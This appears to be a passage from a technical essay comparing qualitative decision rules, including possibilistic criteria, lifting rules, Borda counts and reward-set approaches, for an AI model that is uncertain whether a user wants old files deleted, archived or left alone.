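Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2025), in *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l’inférence*, interpret the grades as betting prices. The certainty of a statement is the highest price an agent would pay for a ticket that pays one unit if the statement is true. With the grades above, an assistant would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if θ1 is true, and would sell that ticket only for a full dollar. No combination of bets it accepts can guarantee it a loss (a Dutch book), because at least one probability distribution lies between all its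 buying and selling prices, and under that distribution no bet it accepts has a negative expected value.

Possibility measures can express only rather crude limits. Destercke explains that each limit takes the form "at least this certain" or "at most this possible", never both for the same event. An engineer can't use them to express that θ3 has a probability between 1 and 5 per cent, or to represent faithfully the statement that one event is at least as probable as another. Ordinary probabilities aren't a special case of possibility measures, so a company with good statistics on a million similar requests would lose information by converting those statistics into possibilities. The probabilistic reading also depends on numerical grades, so an engineer who can only rank the hypotheses can't use it.

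### The pessimistic and optimistic criteria

To choose an action, the assistant also has to know how good each result would be. A qualitative utility is a grade of satisfaction from a finite ordered scale, on which the only operations are taking a minimum, taking a maximum and reversing the order. In the formulas below, μ(θ) is the grade an action gets if θ is true. The file example might look like this:

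| Action | θ1 (plausibility 4) | θ2 (plausibility 3) | θ3 (plausibility 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Archive | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Leave | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a cautious way to combine the two kinds of grade. The pessimistic possibilistic utility of an action is:

min<sub>θ</sub> max(n(π(θ)), μ(θ))

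For each hypothesis, the assistant grades its implausibility and how satisfied the person would be with the action if the hypothesis were true, then takes the larger grade. The action's score is the lowest of these results. For deletion, θ1 contributes max(0, 4) = 4, θ2 contributes max(1, 3) = 3 and θ3 contributes max(2, 0) = 2, so the score is 2. Losing the records would be a disaster if θ3 were true, but θ3 is not plausible enough to lower the score below 2. Archiving gets 3, 4 and 2, and leaving the files alone gets 2, 2 and 2. All three actions score 2, so the assistant has no reason to choose one over another.

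The optimistic criterion looks for one plausible hypothesis under which the action turns out well:

max<sub>θ</sub> min(π(θ), μ(θ))

Deletion scores 4 because θ1 is fully plausible and deletion is ideal if θ1 is true. Archiving the files scores 3 and leaving them alone scores 2, so an assistant that follows the optimistic rule deletes them. This rule is alarming in an assistant with access to people's data, and the case for possibility measures in AI rests mostly on the pessimistic rule.

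The pessimistic scores depend on how plausible θ3 is:

| Plausibility of θ3 | Delete | Archive | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | delete or archive |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | any |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | leave |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | leave |

Raising θ3 by one grade, from 2 to 3, is enough to make the assistant leave the files alone. Researchers have devised refinements that break some of the ties. Even so, archiving is never the single best action. In the earlier calculation with a probability of 0.25 for θ2, archiving had the highest expected utility once the probability of θ3 exceeded about 3 per cent. It was nearly as good as deletion under θ1, better under θ2 and much less harmful under θ3. The pessimistic criterion doesn't add up these advantages, because only an action's weakest point counts.

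Once a disaster reaches the bottom of the scale, its size also stops mattering. With expected utility, increasing the loss from 60 to 600 lowers the probability at which the assistant stops deleting from 3.2 to 0.33 per cent. On the qualitative scale, both losses get a grade of 0, so the assistant stops deleting when θ3 reaches grade 3 in either case. A designer who wants more caution about larger losses needs a longer scale.

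If all three hypotheses are fully plausible, n(π(θ)) is 0 for each of them and an action's score is its lowest grade. Choosing the action with the highest score is then maximin, the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. Dubois and Prade present their criterion as a generalisation of Wald's that accounts for some situations being more plausible than others. Armstrong complained that worst-case rules let a remote danger override everything else. The pessimistic criterion partly avoids this problem, since a hypothesis with a plausibility of 1 can't push any score below 3.

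Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, compare the score to a median. Their example is a driver on the way to a meeting who will be slightly late if the road is clear and very late if there is a traffic jam. The driver's score for this route is the middle one of three grades: the grade of a small delay, the grade of a huge delay, and the driver's confidence that the road is clear. A confident driver acts as if the delay will be small, and one with no confidence acts as if there will be a jam. If the driver's confidence lies between the two delay grades, the score equals that confidence. Changing a grade that is not in the middle affects the score only if it alters which grade is in the middle, whereas an average generally responds to every change.

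### What replaces the independence axiom

Defenders of expected utility support it with axioms, and Dubois and Prade wanted a comparable foundation for their criterion. They followed von Neumann and Morgenstern, except that the agent ranks possibility distributions over outcomes instead of lotteries with known probabilities. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, set out a version with four axioms:

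- The agent can rank all the distributions, and its ranking is transitive.
- If one distribution makes no outcome more possible than another distribution does, the agent likes it at least as much. This is "uncertainty aversion".
- Replacing part of a compound lottery with something equally good makes no difference.
- Every distribution is as good as some gamble in which the best outcome is fully possible and the worst outcome is possible to some degree.

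An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks distributions by the pessimistic criterion. Reversing the second axiom and adjusting the fourth gives the optimistic criterion.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is stronger than the third possibilistic axiom. If an agent prefers X to Y, independence requires it to prefer a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. The possibilistic axiom applies only when X and Y are equally good. If Z is worse than both and fully possible, a pessimistic agent regards each mixture as no better than Z, so it doesn't prefer the mixture containing X.

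Dubois and colleagues started from preferences among acts, as Savage did, and showed which of his axioms fail. The most important is the sure-thing principle, under which results that two actions share should not affect the choice between them. Suppose two ways of tidying up both get grade 3 under θ1 and θ3, but under θ2 the first gets 4 and the second gets 2. With plausibilities of 4, 3 and 2, they score 3 and 2, so the assistant prefers the first. If both would instead destroy needed records under θ3, and so get 0 there, both score 2 and the assistant no longer prefers either.

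The pessimistic criterion can erase a preference in this way but can't reverse one, so it doesn't fit the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, where adding a prize for blue to both bets reverses the preference. Anyone who rejects the sure-thing principle because of Ellsberg needs a more general measure of belief than possibility. Dubois and colleagues allow for one in their broadest theorem, which assumes only that an event never becomes less credible when more states are added to it. The theorem evaluates actions with a formula called the Sugeno integral, of which the pessimistic and optimistic criteria are special cases.

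The pessimistic criterion obeys an axiom called conjunctive dominance instead of the sure-thing principle. Suppose the agent prefers each of two actions to leaving the files alone, and a third action gives the worse of their two results under each hypothesis. The agent must then also prefer the third action to leaving the files alone.

Conjunctive dominance excludes ordinary averaging. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. One action is worth 10 under the first hypothesis and −2 under the second, and another action has these values swapped. Both have an expected utility of 4, which is better than doing nothing. But under either hypothesis, the worse of the two results is −2, which is worse than doing nothing. An agent that obeys conjunctive dominance therefore can't prefer both actions to doing nothing.

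Dubois and colleagues show that averaging conflicts even with a weaker version, in which one of the two better actions has a guaranteed result. Gamble A pays 1000 with a probability of 0.93 and 2 otherwise. Gamble B pays 3 with a probability of 0.93 and 100 otherwise, for an average of 9.79. Gamble A and a guaranteed payment of 10 both have higher averages than gamble B. But capping gamble A's prizes at 10 lowers its average to 9.44, below that of gamble B.

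Which axiom seems more reasonable depends partly on how often the decision comes up. Dubois and colleagues designed their framework for decisions an agent faces only once, and they describe someone who averages as acting as though the problem would keep recurring. The owner of the files faces the decision once, so a good average doesn't help them if their own case goes badly. But a company whose assistant receives the same instruction from a million people faces the decision repeatedly, and the average is a good description of what will happen across all of them.

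The qualitative axioms also keep two of Savage's assumptions that are doubtful for human values. The agent must be able to rank every pair of acts, which rules out incommensurable options, and each consequence must have the same grade in every state of the world. Both assumptions are as much of a problem here as they are for expected utility.

### Giang and Shenoy's objection

Suppose one action is certain to lead to the worst outcome, while another may lead to the best or the worst, and both are fully possible. The pessimistic criterion scores both actions 0. Giang and Shenoy consider it unreasonable to be indifferent between a certain worst outcome and a gamble that might lead to the best. The optimistic criterion has the opposite problem, since it ranks a guaranteed best outcome no higher than a gamble that might lead to the worst.

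They blame the axiom of uncertainty aversion. It turns a fact about information into a preference, because a distribution that rules out more outcomes counts as at least as good as one that rules out fewer, even when the only outcome left is terrible. They also object to having separate theories for pessimists and optimists, since in expected utility theory a cautious person and a bold one use the same rule with different utilities.

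Their own theory gives each outcome a pair of grades. To find the pair, the agent adjusts a gamble between the best and worst outcomes until it is as good as the outcome being graded. The first grade is the possibility of the best outcome in that gamble, and the second is the possibility of the worst. At least one grade must be at the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, the pairs run from (4, 0), the best outcome for certain, through (4, 4), where both outcomes are fully possible, to (0, 4), the worst outcome for certain.

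To score an action, the assistant takes the pair for each hypothesis and caps both grades at the plausibility of that hypothesis. It then combines the highest first grade with the highest second grade. Suppose the satisfaction grades 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 correspond to (4, 0), (4, 2), (4, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 4), and the plausibilities are again 4, 3 and 2. Deletion contributes (4, 0) under θ1, (3, 2) under θ2 and (0, 2) under θ3, so it scores (4, 2). Archiving also scores (4, 2), and leaving the files alone scores (4, 4), which is lower. If the plausibility of θ3 rises to 3, deletion and archiving drop to (4, 3), which is still better than (4, 4). Under the original pessimistic criterion, the assistant would have left the files alone.

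Giang and Shenoy prove that the pessimistic criterion is the special case in which every outcome is as good as some gamble with a fully possible best outcome. In the example, the grades 4 to 0 would have to correspond to pairs from (4, 0) to (4, 4), so losing the records would be no worse than a gamble that might turn out perfectly. Their theory avoids this odd result, but it is also considerably less cautious. Somebody has to decide which results are better or worse than the midpoint (4, 4), and an assistant's willingness to delete files depends on that decision.

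Giang later gave a foundation that connects possibility with ordinary chances. The agent faces a roulette wheel with known odds, a question about which it knows nothing, and an event about which it has some opinion. Suppose it doesn't care whether it learns the answer to the question before or after it learns about the event, and a more limited version of this condition holds for the wheel. Then, given some further assumptions, its opinions about the event must follow the maximum rule of possibility theory. If the condition held without limits for the wheel, they would have to be probabilities. This approach would let an assistant combine statistics about many users with a rough judgement about the one it is serving.

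### What the criteria ask of people

The qualitative approach is attractive mainly because it doesn't require numbers that people can't supply. Few people could confirm the one-in-thirty gamble behind the entry of −2 for archiving under θ3, but most could say whether a result would be ideal, acceptable, annoying or disastrous. A designer also no longer has to worry that changing 10 to 100 in the θ1 column will cause the assistant to delete the files, since the best result stays at the top of the scale whatever number it is given.

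The qualitative approach can also make a recommendation easier to explain. *Using arguments for making decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2012) defines an action's pessimistic score as the strength of the best argument for it. An argument is only as strong as its least certain premise, and it is weaker when the action fails to meet more important goals. In the paper's example, someone under a cloudy sky wants to stay dry and, less importantly, to avoid carrying an umbrella. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, not carrying the umbrella has a priority of 1. Taking the umbrella scores 3, because it is certain to keep the person dry and fails only the minor goal. Leaving it at home scores 0, because rain is fully possible.

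The engineer still has to make difficult judgements. A grade of 2 for θ3 permits deletion and a grade of 3 forbids it. No measurement would show which grade is right, just as none would show whether a probability should be 1 or 5 per cent. A five-step scale leaves less to argue about, but each step has a larger effect on the decision. The formulas also compare plausibility with satisfaction, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that placing both on a common scale is a strong assumption.

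### Existing work on learning preferences

No published system appears to learn a person's values and then choose actions by the pessimistic criterion. In the umbrella example, the weather is uncertain but the person's goals are known, whereas an assistant interpreting an instruction is uncertain about the goals. Giang observed that mainstream AI researchers used probability almost exclusively. In Giang's view, the gap between them and possibility theorists had widened, partly because supporters of possibility theory had paid too little attention to how its grades relate to people's choices.

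The closest work comes from multi-criteria decision aiding, a field that helps people choose between options with several advantages and drawbacks. Adam and Destercke's *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (2021) puts a possibility distribution over the ways a user might weigh the criteria. The user compares two options at a time, and each answer comes with a certainty α between 0 and 1. Weightings that agree with the answer keep a possibility of 1, and the others drop to 1 − α. To combine answers, the program can give each weighting the lowest possibility it gets from any answer.

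In their example, a user choosing a sandwich puts 90 per cent of the weight on flavour and 10 per cent on price, and therefore prefers an expensive duck sandwich to a fish sandwich, but chooses fish by mistake. If the program treats this answer as certain, it permanently rules out the user's real preferences. If it gives the answer a certainty of 0.7, those preferences keep a possibility of 0.3. The user then chooses duck over ham with a certainty of 0.9, which reduces the possibility of every weighting that favours fish to 0.1. The real preferences are again among the most plausible, but no weighting has a possibility above 0.3, so the program can detect that something is wrong with the answers or with its model of the user.

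Adam and Destercke tested the method on simulated users who answered correctly 70 per cent of the time and at random otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1, its recommendations fell short of the best option by 0.044 on average when α was 0.7, compared with 0.105 when the program treated every answer as certain. Part of the improvement probably came from ending the questioning as soon as the program detected a contradiction.

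This method calculates numerical values for the options instead of using qualitative utilities. It recommends the option whose worst-case regret, averaged over levels of plausibility, is smallest. Regret is the shortfall from the best available option. Gaudillier and colleagues know of very few attempts to combine possibility theory with numerical preferences. They developed ways to draw conclusions from a user's uncertain and sometimes contradictory statements, but left open how a program should decide when the statements conflict.

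The certainty grades raise a practical problem, because asking people for the highest price they would pay for a bet on their own answer brings back the kind of number the qualitative approach was meant to avoid. Adam and Destercke suggest letting users choose from a short list of phrases, or having an analyst set one value for all the answers. Nobody has established how well real users would cope with either. In 2026 Destercke was still presenting results from simulations, commenting that "catching real users in the wild is another job altogether".

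## The case for rules that use only orderings

The pessimistic possibilistic criterion compares implausibility with satisfaction, and separate rankings of the two don't determine how to make that comparison. Some decision theorists have therefore looked for rules that use only an ordering of events by plausibility and an ordering of outcomes by preference.

### Two encodings of the same orderings

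Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, constructed a case in which this gap reverses a decision. There are two states of the world, the first more plausible than the second, and four outcomes, from x1 (the best) to x4 (the worst). Action f leads to x1 in the first state and x4 in the second. Action g leads to x2 in the first state and x3 in the second. To apply the pessimistic criterion, somebody has to turn the orderings into grades. Fargier and Perny gave the states plausibilities of 1 and 0.5 and tried two sets of satisfaction grades:

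| Encoding | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Score of f | Score of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Both encodings rank the outcomes in the same order, but the first favours f and the second favours g. The second state has an implausibility of 0.5. In the first encoding every outcome is graded below 0.5, so what happens in that state makes no difference. In the second encoding every outcome is graded above 0.5, so f's bad result in that state counts in full.

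The file example has the same weakness. An engineer who only ranks θ1 above θ2 and θ2 above θ3 could write that ranking as 4, 3 and 2, which makes all three actions tie, or as 4, 3 and 1, which rules out leaving the files alone.

The missing assumption, which decision theorists call commensurability, is that plausibility and satisfaction share a common scale. Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, traces it to the continuity axiom, which states that every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. An engineer who accepts the axiom should be able to say how plausible a disaster has to be before a gamble is as bad as moving the archived records back.

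Defenders of the criterion can reply that anyone who accepts Savage's framework already has the common scale, a point Dubois and colleagues make in their work on Sugeno integrals. An agent that can rank all acts can rank a bet on an event against a guaranteed outcome, and the two get the same grade when the agent is indifferent between them. This is correct, but it assumes the complete ranking of acts that the engineer wanted the theory to supply.

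### Comparing satisfaction across hypotheses

Uncertainty about values also requires comparing satisfaction across hypotheses. The pessimistic criterion takes a minimum across them, so the assistant has to know whether deletion would satisfy a person for whom θ3 is true less than untouched files would satisfy a person for whom θ1 is true.

When θ3 is fully plausible and gives deleting, archiving and leaving the files their original satisfaction grades of 0, 1 and 2, the assistant leaves the files alone. Grades of 2, 3 and 4 would still describe someone who prefers leaving to archiving and archiving to deleting. But the three actions would then score 2, 3 and 2, so the assistant would archive the files.

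We can't determine which set of grades is right by asking about θ3 alone. Expected utility has a related problem, since it requires comparing the sizes of gaps under different hypotheses. The pessimistic criterion requires comparing levels instead, which is not obviously easier.

### The lifting rule

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, studied a rule that avoids both comparisons. It "lifts" an ordering of events and an ordering of outcomes to an ordering of actions:

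f is at least as good as g if and only if [f ≥ g] is at least as plausible as [g ≥ f]

Here [f ≥ g] is the set of hypotheses under which f does at least as well as g. The rule resembles a weighted majority vote in which the hypotheses are the voters. For each hypothesis, the assistant needs to know only which of the two actions is better. It never has to compare satisfaction with plausibility, or satisfaction under θ1 with satisfaction under θ3.

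Fargier and Perny showed that this is almost the only purely ordinal rule available. Their axiom of Qualitative Independence requires an agent to rank two pairs of actions the same way if the hypotheses under which the first action is better than, worse than or equal to the second are the same for both pairs. In the file example, changing the loss from deletion under θ3 from 60 to 3 or 600 would not affect the choice between deleting and archiving, because archiving would still be better under θ3.

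They proved that an agent satisfies this axiom exactly when it follows a lifting rule. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank all guaranteed outcomes, that it regards every action as at least as good as itself, and that its ranking of outcomes is the same in every state. It doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of actions.

Assuming a single ranking of outcomes is awkward here, because value hypotheses differ in how they rank outcomes. Fargier and Perny considered giving each state its own ranking, but concluded that this would not really help, because the agent would still have to combine the rankings into one and would face similar difficulties.

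Under the same assumptions, lifting rules have the advantage of obeying Savage's sure-thing principle, which the pessimistic criterion violates. If two ways of tidying up differ only under θ2 and lead to the same disaster under θ3, a lifting rule that uses probabilities still ranks the one that is better under θ2 higher, provided θ2 has nonzero probability, because the shared disaster adds the same weight to both sides.

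### A cycle with three hypotheses

Suppose the owner of the files has asked for tidier folders, and the assistant can sort them by date, by project or by file type. It considers three hypotheses about the person's ranking and gives each a probability of one third:

| Hypothesis | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| θa | date | project | type |
| θb | project | type | date |
| θc | type | date | project |

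Sorting by date is better than sorting by project under θa and θc, so it is better with a probability of two thirds. Project is better than type under θa and θb, and type is better than date under θb and θc. The assistant therefore prefers date to project, project to type, and type to date. Whichever it chooses, it prefers another option, and if it acted on each preference in turn, it would never stop re-sorting the folders.

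This is Condorcet's paradox from the theory of voting. Fargier and Perny used the same pattern and noted that the cycle disappears with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because the first hypothesis is then more probable than the other two together. Unequal probabilities do not always remove the cycle, however. Dubois and colleagues gave an example with six states, three with probability 2/9 and three with probability 1/9, in which three actions form a cycle, each beating the next by 5/9 to 4/9.

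Cycles don't arise in every decision. In the original file example with equal probabilities, archiving the file beats both deleting it and leaving it. An assistant with a short list of actions might never encounter a cycle, but the designer of a general-purpose assistant can't count on that. Fargier and Perny considered requiring consistency only among feasible actions, and found that the problem remains once the agent can freely combine three outcomes with three states.

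### What transitivity costs

The simplest remedy is to require that strict preference be transitive, so that an agent that prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. This sounds harmless, but together with the lifting rule it changes what "more plausible" can mean. Dubois and colleagues prove this with three actions, which look like this when there are three hypotheses:

| Action | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 |
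|---|---|---|---|
| f | best | middle | middle |
| g | middle | best | middle |
| h | worst | best | best |

Assume that θ1 is more plausible than either θ2 or θ3 alone. f is better than g under θ1, worse under θ2 and equally good under θ3, so the agent prefers f to g. g is better than h under θ1, worse under θ3 and equally good under θ2, so the agent prefers g to h. The agent must then prefer f to h, by transitivity. But f is better than h only under θ1, and h is better under both other hypotheses. The agent must therefore treat θ1 as more plausible than θ2 and θ3 combined.

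With possibility measures, if θ1 is more possible than θ2 and more possible than θ3, it is also more possible than "θ2 or θ3", because the possibility of "θ2 or θ3" is the larger of the two grades. Probabilities don't generally have this property. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, θ1 is more likely than either rival but less likely than the two together. *Qualitative decision theory* accordingly finds that ordinal invariance, the requirement that only the orderings matter, leads to comparative possibility and conflicts with probability.

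Fargier and Perny showed that exactly one group of hypotheses is then predominant, provided that strict preference is transitive and there are at least three outcomes of different quality. If f is better than g under every hypothesis in the group, the agent prefers f, whatever the hypotheses outside the group imply. If two hypotheses in the group disagree, the agent has no strict preference. Voting theorists call this an oligarchy.

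If indifference must also be transitive, and every pair of actions comparable, the oligarchy reduces to a dictatorship. All the hypotheses the agent takes seriously then form a strict order. The agent follows the first, uses the second only if the first is neutral, and so on. Such an agent can't represent complete ignorance, because it can't regard two hypotheses as equally plausible.

Fargier and Perny also tried a weaker requirement, which forbids cycles but allows other failures of transitivity. Under this requirement, at least one state still has an absolute veto.

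*Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, by Dubois, Fargier and Perny, later tightened the connection with possibility theory by adding postulates of unanimity and anonymity to transitive strict preference. The agent's confidence in events must then take the form of a necessity measure, which is unique apart from the labels on the scale. In this version the most plausible hypotheses carry the most weight, but a less plausible one can affect the decision when all the more plausible ones are neutral. Suppose the assistant could delete the files outright or copy them to a free cloud account first, and θ1 and θ2 are indifferent between the two. Then θ3 determines the choice, and the assistant makes the copy.

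If θ1 favours deleting without a copy even slightly, perhaps because copying takes a minute, the assistant doesn't make one.

### The lifting rule and the old files

With plausibilities of 4, 3 and 2 for θ1, θ2 and θ3, the possibilistic lifting rule gives these results:

| Comparison | Better under | Plausibility | Worse under | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete against archive | θ1 | 4 | θ2, θ3 | 3 |
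| Delete against leave | θ1, θ2 | 4 | θ3 | 2 |
| Archive against leave | θ1, θ2 | 4 | θ3 | 2 |

The assistant deletes the files. The calculation never uses the entry of −60, so the assistant would delete them even if the loss were a thousand times larger. Raising the plausibility of θ3 from 2 to 3 does not change the decision either, although under the pessimistic criterion that change led the assistant to leave the files alone.

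If θ3 rises to 4, all three comparisons tie, and the assistant goes straight from confidently choosing deletion to having no reason to prefer any action. Archiving is the sole winner only when θ2 is the single most plausible hypothesis, so it never wins as a compromise.

Equal plausibility also produces odd patterns of indifference. Suppose θ2 and θ3 both have grade 4 and θ1 has grade 3. The assistant then prefers archiving to deleting, since archiving is better under both leading hypotheses. But it is indifferent between leaving the files alone and either of those actions, so no scoring of the three actions could reproduce its judgements.

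Replacing possibility with probability doesn't make the rule cautious. If θ1 has probability 0.51 and θ3 has probability 0.49, deletion beats both alternatives by a narrow majority, although its expected utility is about −24.

Dubois, Fargier and Prade acknowledged this problem. They tested their rule on Savage's example of a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the omelette, break it into a cup first, or throw it away. Using the cup is an obvious precaution, since it protects the other five eggs and adds only a little washing-up. But the lifting rule has the cook break the egg straight into the omelette if it is more likely to be fresh, and throw it away if it is more likely to be rotten. If neither is more likely, all three actions tie. The rule never ranks the cup above both other actions, just as it rarely ranks archiving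 first in the file example.

The underlying logic is default reasoning, in which people assume things are normal until they learn otherwise. This is a sensible way to form beliefs. Most people who say "Clear out my old files" probably do mean θ1, and an assistant that had to state its best guess should say so. But having a best guess does not by itself justify acting on it when a wrong guess would destroy something.

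An engineer could try to be more careful by declining to rank some hypotheses. The assistant would then work with a family of possibility distributions and prefer one action to another only if every distribution supported that preference. According to Dubois and colleagues, this rule is too indecisive to offer much guidance. Dubois and Fargier conclude in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* that qualitative rules in general tend to be indecisive, too adventurous because they focus on the most plausible states, or too coarse to separate the options.

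### Adding a standard of acceptability

The only way to avoid the theorem about lifting rules is to give up Qualitative Independence. Fargier and Perny suggested keeping the ordinal part of the axiom but letting the comparison of two actions depend on a third point of reference. The agent sets an aspiration level for each state and prefers the action that is more likely to reach it.

In the file example, the standard could be that the person loses nothing they need. Archiving the files and leaving them alone both meet this standard under all three hypotheses, so the assistant is certain to degree 4 that each is acceptable. Deletion meets it only under θ1 and θ2, so the assistant is certain to degree 2 that deletion is acceptable. It therefore rejects deletion, and no one has to assign a number to the loss.

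This ordinal rule protects the records, but only because of the standard it uses. If the standard were that some disk space becomes free under θ1 and the folders become tidier under θ2, deletion would do as well as archiving. The rule is also inflexible. With "nothing needed is lost" as the standard, the assistant refuses to delete the records if θ3 is at all plausible, even if they are trivial and the disk is full.

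### The Borda count in moral philosophy

Philosophers have met the same problem in studying what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) recommends, by default, maximising expected "choiceworthiness", the moral counterpart of expected utility. But some theories only rank options. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. Other theories give the gaps definite sizes, but nobody knows how to compare those sizes between theories. For example, a theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and it isn't clear under which theory the choice matters more.

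Several philosophers thought these problems ruled out any sensible compromise between moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, and adapt a method from voting theory, with moral theories in place of voters. They reject the proposal that people should follow the theory they find most credible, which is close to what a transitive lifting rule recommends, and defend a weighted Borda count instead. In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill presents this as part of a broader view that the right rule depends on how much information the theories provide.

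Under the Borda count, an option gets one point from a theory for each option it beats, and the agent weights the points by its confidence in the theory. In the file example, the value hypotheses take the place of theories:

| Action | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Score with probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Archive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |

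The Borda count can't produce cycles, because every action gets a score. In the example with three ways of sorting folders, all three options tie with a score of 1. The count also gives some credit to compromises. With equal probabilities, archiving scores 1.33, deleting 1 and leaving 0.67. But like the lifting rule, the count doesn't account for how bad a disaster would be. In the table, the assistant deletes the files, although archiving has the higher expected utility.

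The main objection is that the scores depend on how the designer divides up the options. Suppose the designer replaces "archive" with three actions: archiving to an external drive, to a cloud account, or to another folder. Under every hypothesis, the person prefers them in that order, and together they take the place of "archive" in the old rankings. Deletion now gets 4, 1 and 0 points under the three hypotheses, for a score of 3.05. Archiving to the external drive gets 3, 4 and 3 points, for a score of 3.25. The assistant therefore archives to the external drive instead of deleting, although nobody has learned anything new about the person.

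The same example in reverse violates a condition called contraction consistency. The assistant chooses the external drive from a list of five options. If the cloud account and the other folder become unavailable, it switches to deletion, even though it wasn't going to use the account or the folder.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties. A designer could make the three archiving options share the weight of a single option, but this raises the same difficulty as dividing a probability among variants of θ1.

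Critics also complain that the Borda count implicitly brings back cardinal utility, because it treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Under θ3, the step from leaving the files to archiving them is worth one point, and so is the step from archiving them to losing them for good. If a theory really has no measurable gaps between options, equal gaps are as made up as any others.

*Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) also applies the same mathematics to a single decision-maker who is unsure about their own future preferences and has only ordinal information, which they can't compare across the possibilities. Combining the rankings is then a question of rational choice rather than fairness between people. The same is true for an assistant serving one user.

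### What comparisons alone can guarantee

Much of the data that developers use to train AI assistants is ordinal. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, without saying how much better. Simple arithmetic shows what a designer can promise from such data.

Suppose action A is better than action B under hypotheses with a total probability of m, and no two outcomes differ by more than R units of utility. B can gain on A only under the remaining hypotheses, and by at most R units. So if the assistant chooses A, its expected utility falls short of B's by at most

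(1 − m) · R

Nobody can improve this bound without more information, because A might be barely better where it wins and R units worse where it loses. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, deletion beats archiving with m = 0.70. The utilities in the original table run from −60 to 10, so R is 70 and the shortfall is at most 21 units. The actual shortfall is 1.1. If losing the records has a utility of −600 instead, the limit rises to 183 and the actual shortfall to 28.1, but every comparison between the two actions stays the same. A designer therefore needs to know how bad the worst outcome is to guarantee a useful limit on the shortfall, and the comparisons don't include that information.

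People's inconsistent choices can provide some information about how much better one option is than another. For two options whose utilities differ by d, the Boltzmann model puts the probability of choosing the better one at 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). If β is 0.1, people choose the better option about 60 per cent of the time when the gap is 4 and about 99.7 per cent of the time when it is 58. A designer who trusts the model can infer the relative sizes of the gaps from these frequencies. The method fails for the largest gaps if people are reliable. With β = 1, almost nobody would choose wrongly across a gap of 58 or of 598, so no realistic amount of data would distinguish a serious loss from a catastrophe.

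It also matters who made the comparisons. Suppose 60 per cent of a thousand users, asked once each, prefer deleting their old files to archiving them. Perhaps all of them slightly prefer deletion and often answer carelessly. Or perhaps 600 firmly want the files gone and 400 need their records. The data are identical in both cases, but deleting by default is reasonable in the first and would destroy records that 400 people need in the second. Asking each user again would help distinguish the cases. If the answers are independent, careless users would repeat their first answer only about 52 per cent of the time, while users with firm preferences would almost always repeat it.

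## The case for a set of utility functions judged by its worst member

A designer can use cardinal utilities, but not comparisons between actions, to work out how bad a wrong choice could be. Some researchers argue that an assistant with cardinal utilities can manage without probabilities. It keeps every utility function that fits the evidence, puts no weights on them, and looks for an action whose result is acceptable under all of them.

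### Why evidence leaves a set

Inverse reinforcement learning represents what a person wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each step of a task. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set as all the reward functions under which the person's observed behaviour is the best possible. For people who make mistakes, the set contains the reward functions under which their behaviour falls short of the best by an amount within given limits.

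More data doesn't usually reduce this set to a single member. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains after unlimited data. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns the true reward function R* into observations. A learner can at most find some reward function R for which f(R) = f(R*).

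Some of the remaining differences are harmless. For example, a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards and Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole task, the added terms sum to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the same behaviour remains best.

Other differences between reward functions matter as soon as circumstances change. Suppose a person has only used a computer whose recycle bin fails half the time, and deleting a file there is worth 4 on average. Deletion might be worth 4 whether or not the file can be recovered, or it might be worth 68 if the file can be recovered and −60 if it can't. The average is the same, so the person would behave identically in both cases. But on a computer without a recycle bin, deletion is worth 4 under the first reward function and −60 under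 the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a machine learns in one environment and acts in another where actions have different effects, the data may put no limit on what those actions are worth. The result covers any data that depend only on the average long-run value of each action, such as demonstrations by a perfect or Boltzmann-rational person. It assumes that a reward can depend on the state an action leads to.

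Comparisons also leave uncertainty about what a person values. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives examples of two reward functions that would lead a person to express the same preferences between short stretches of behaviour, even though different actions are best under each.

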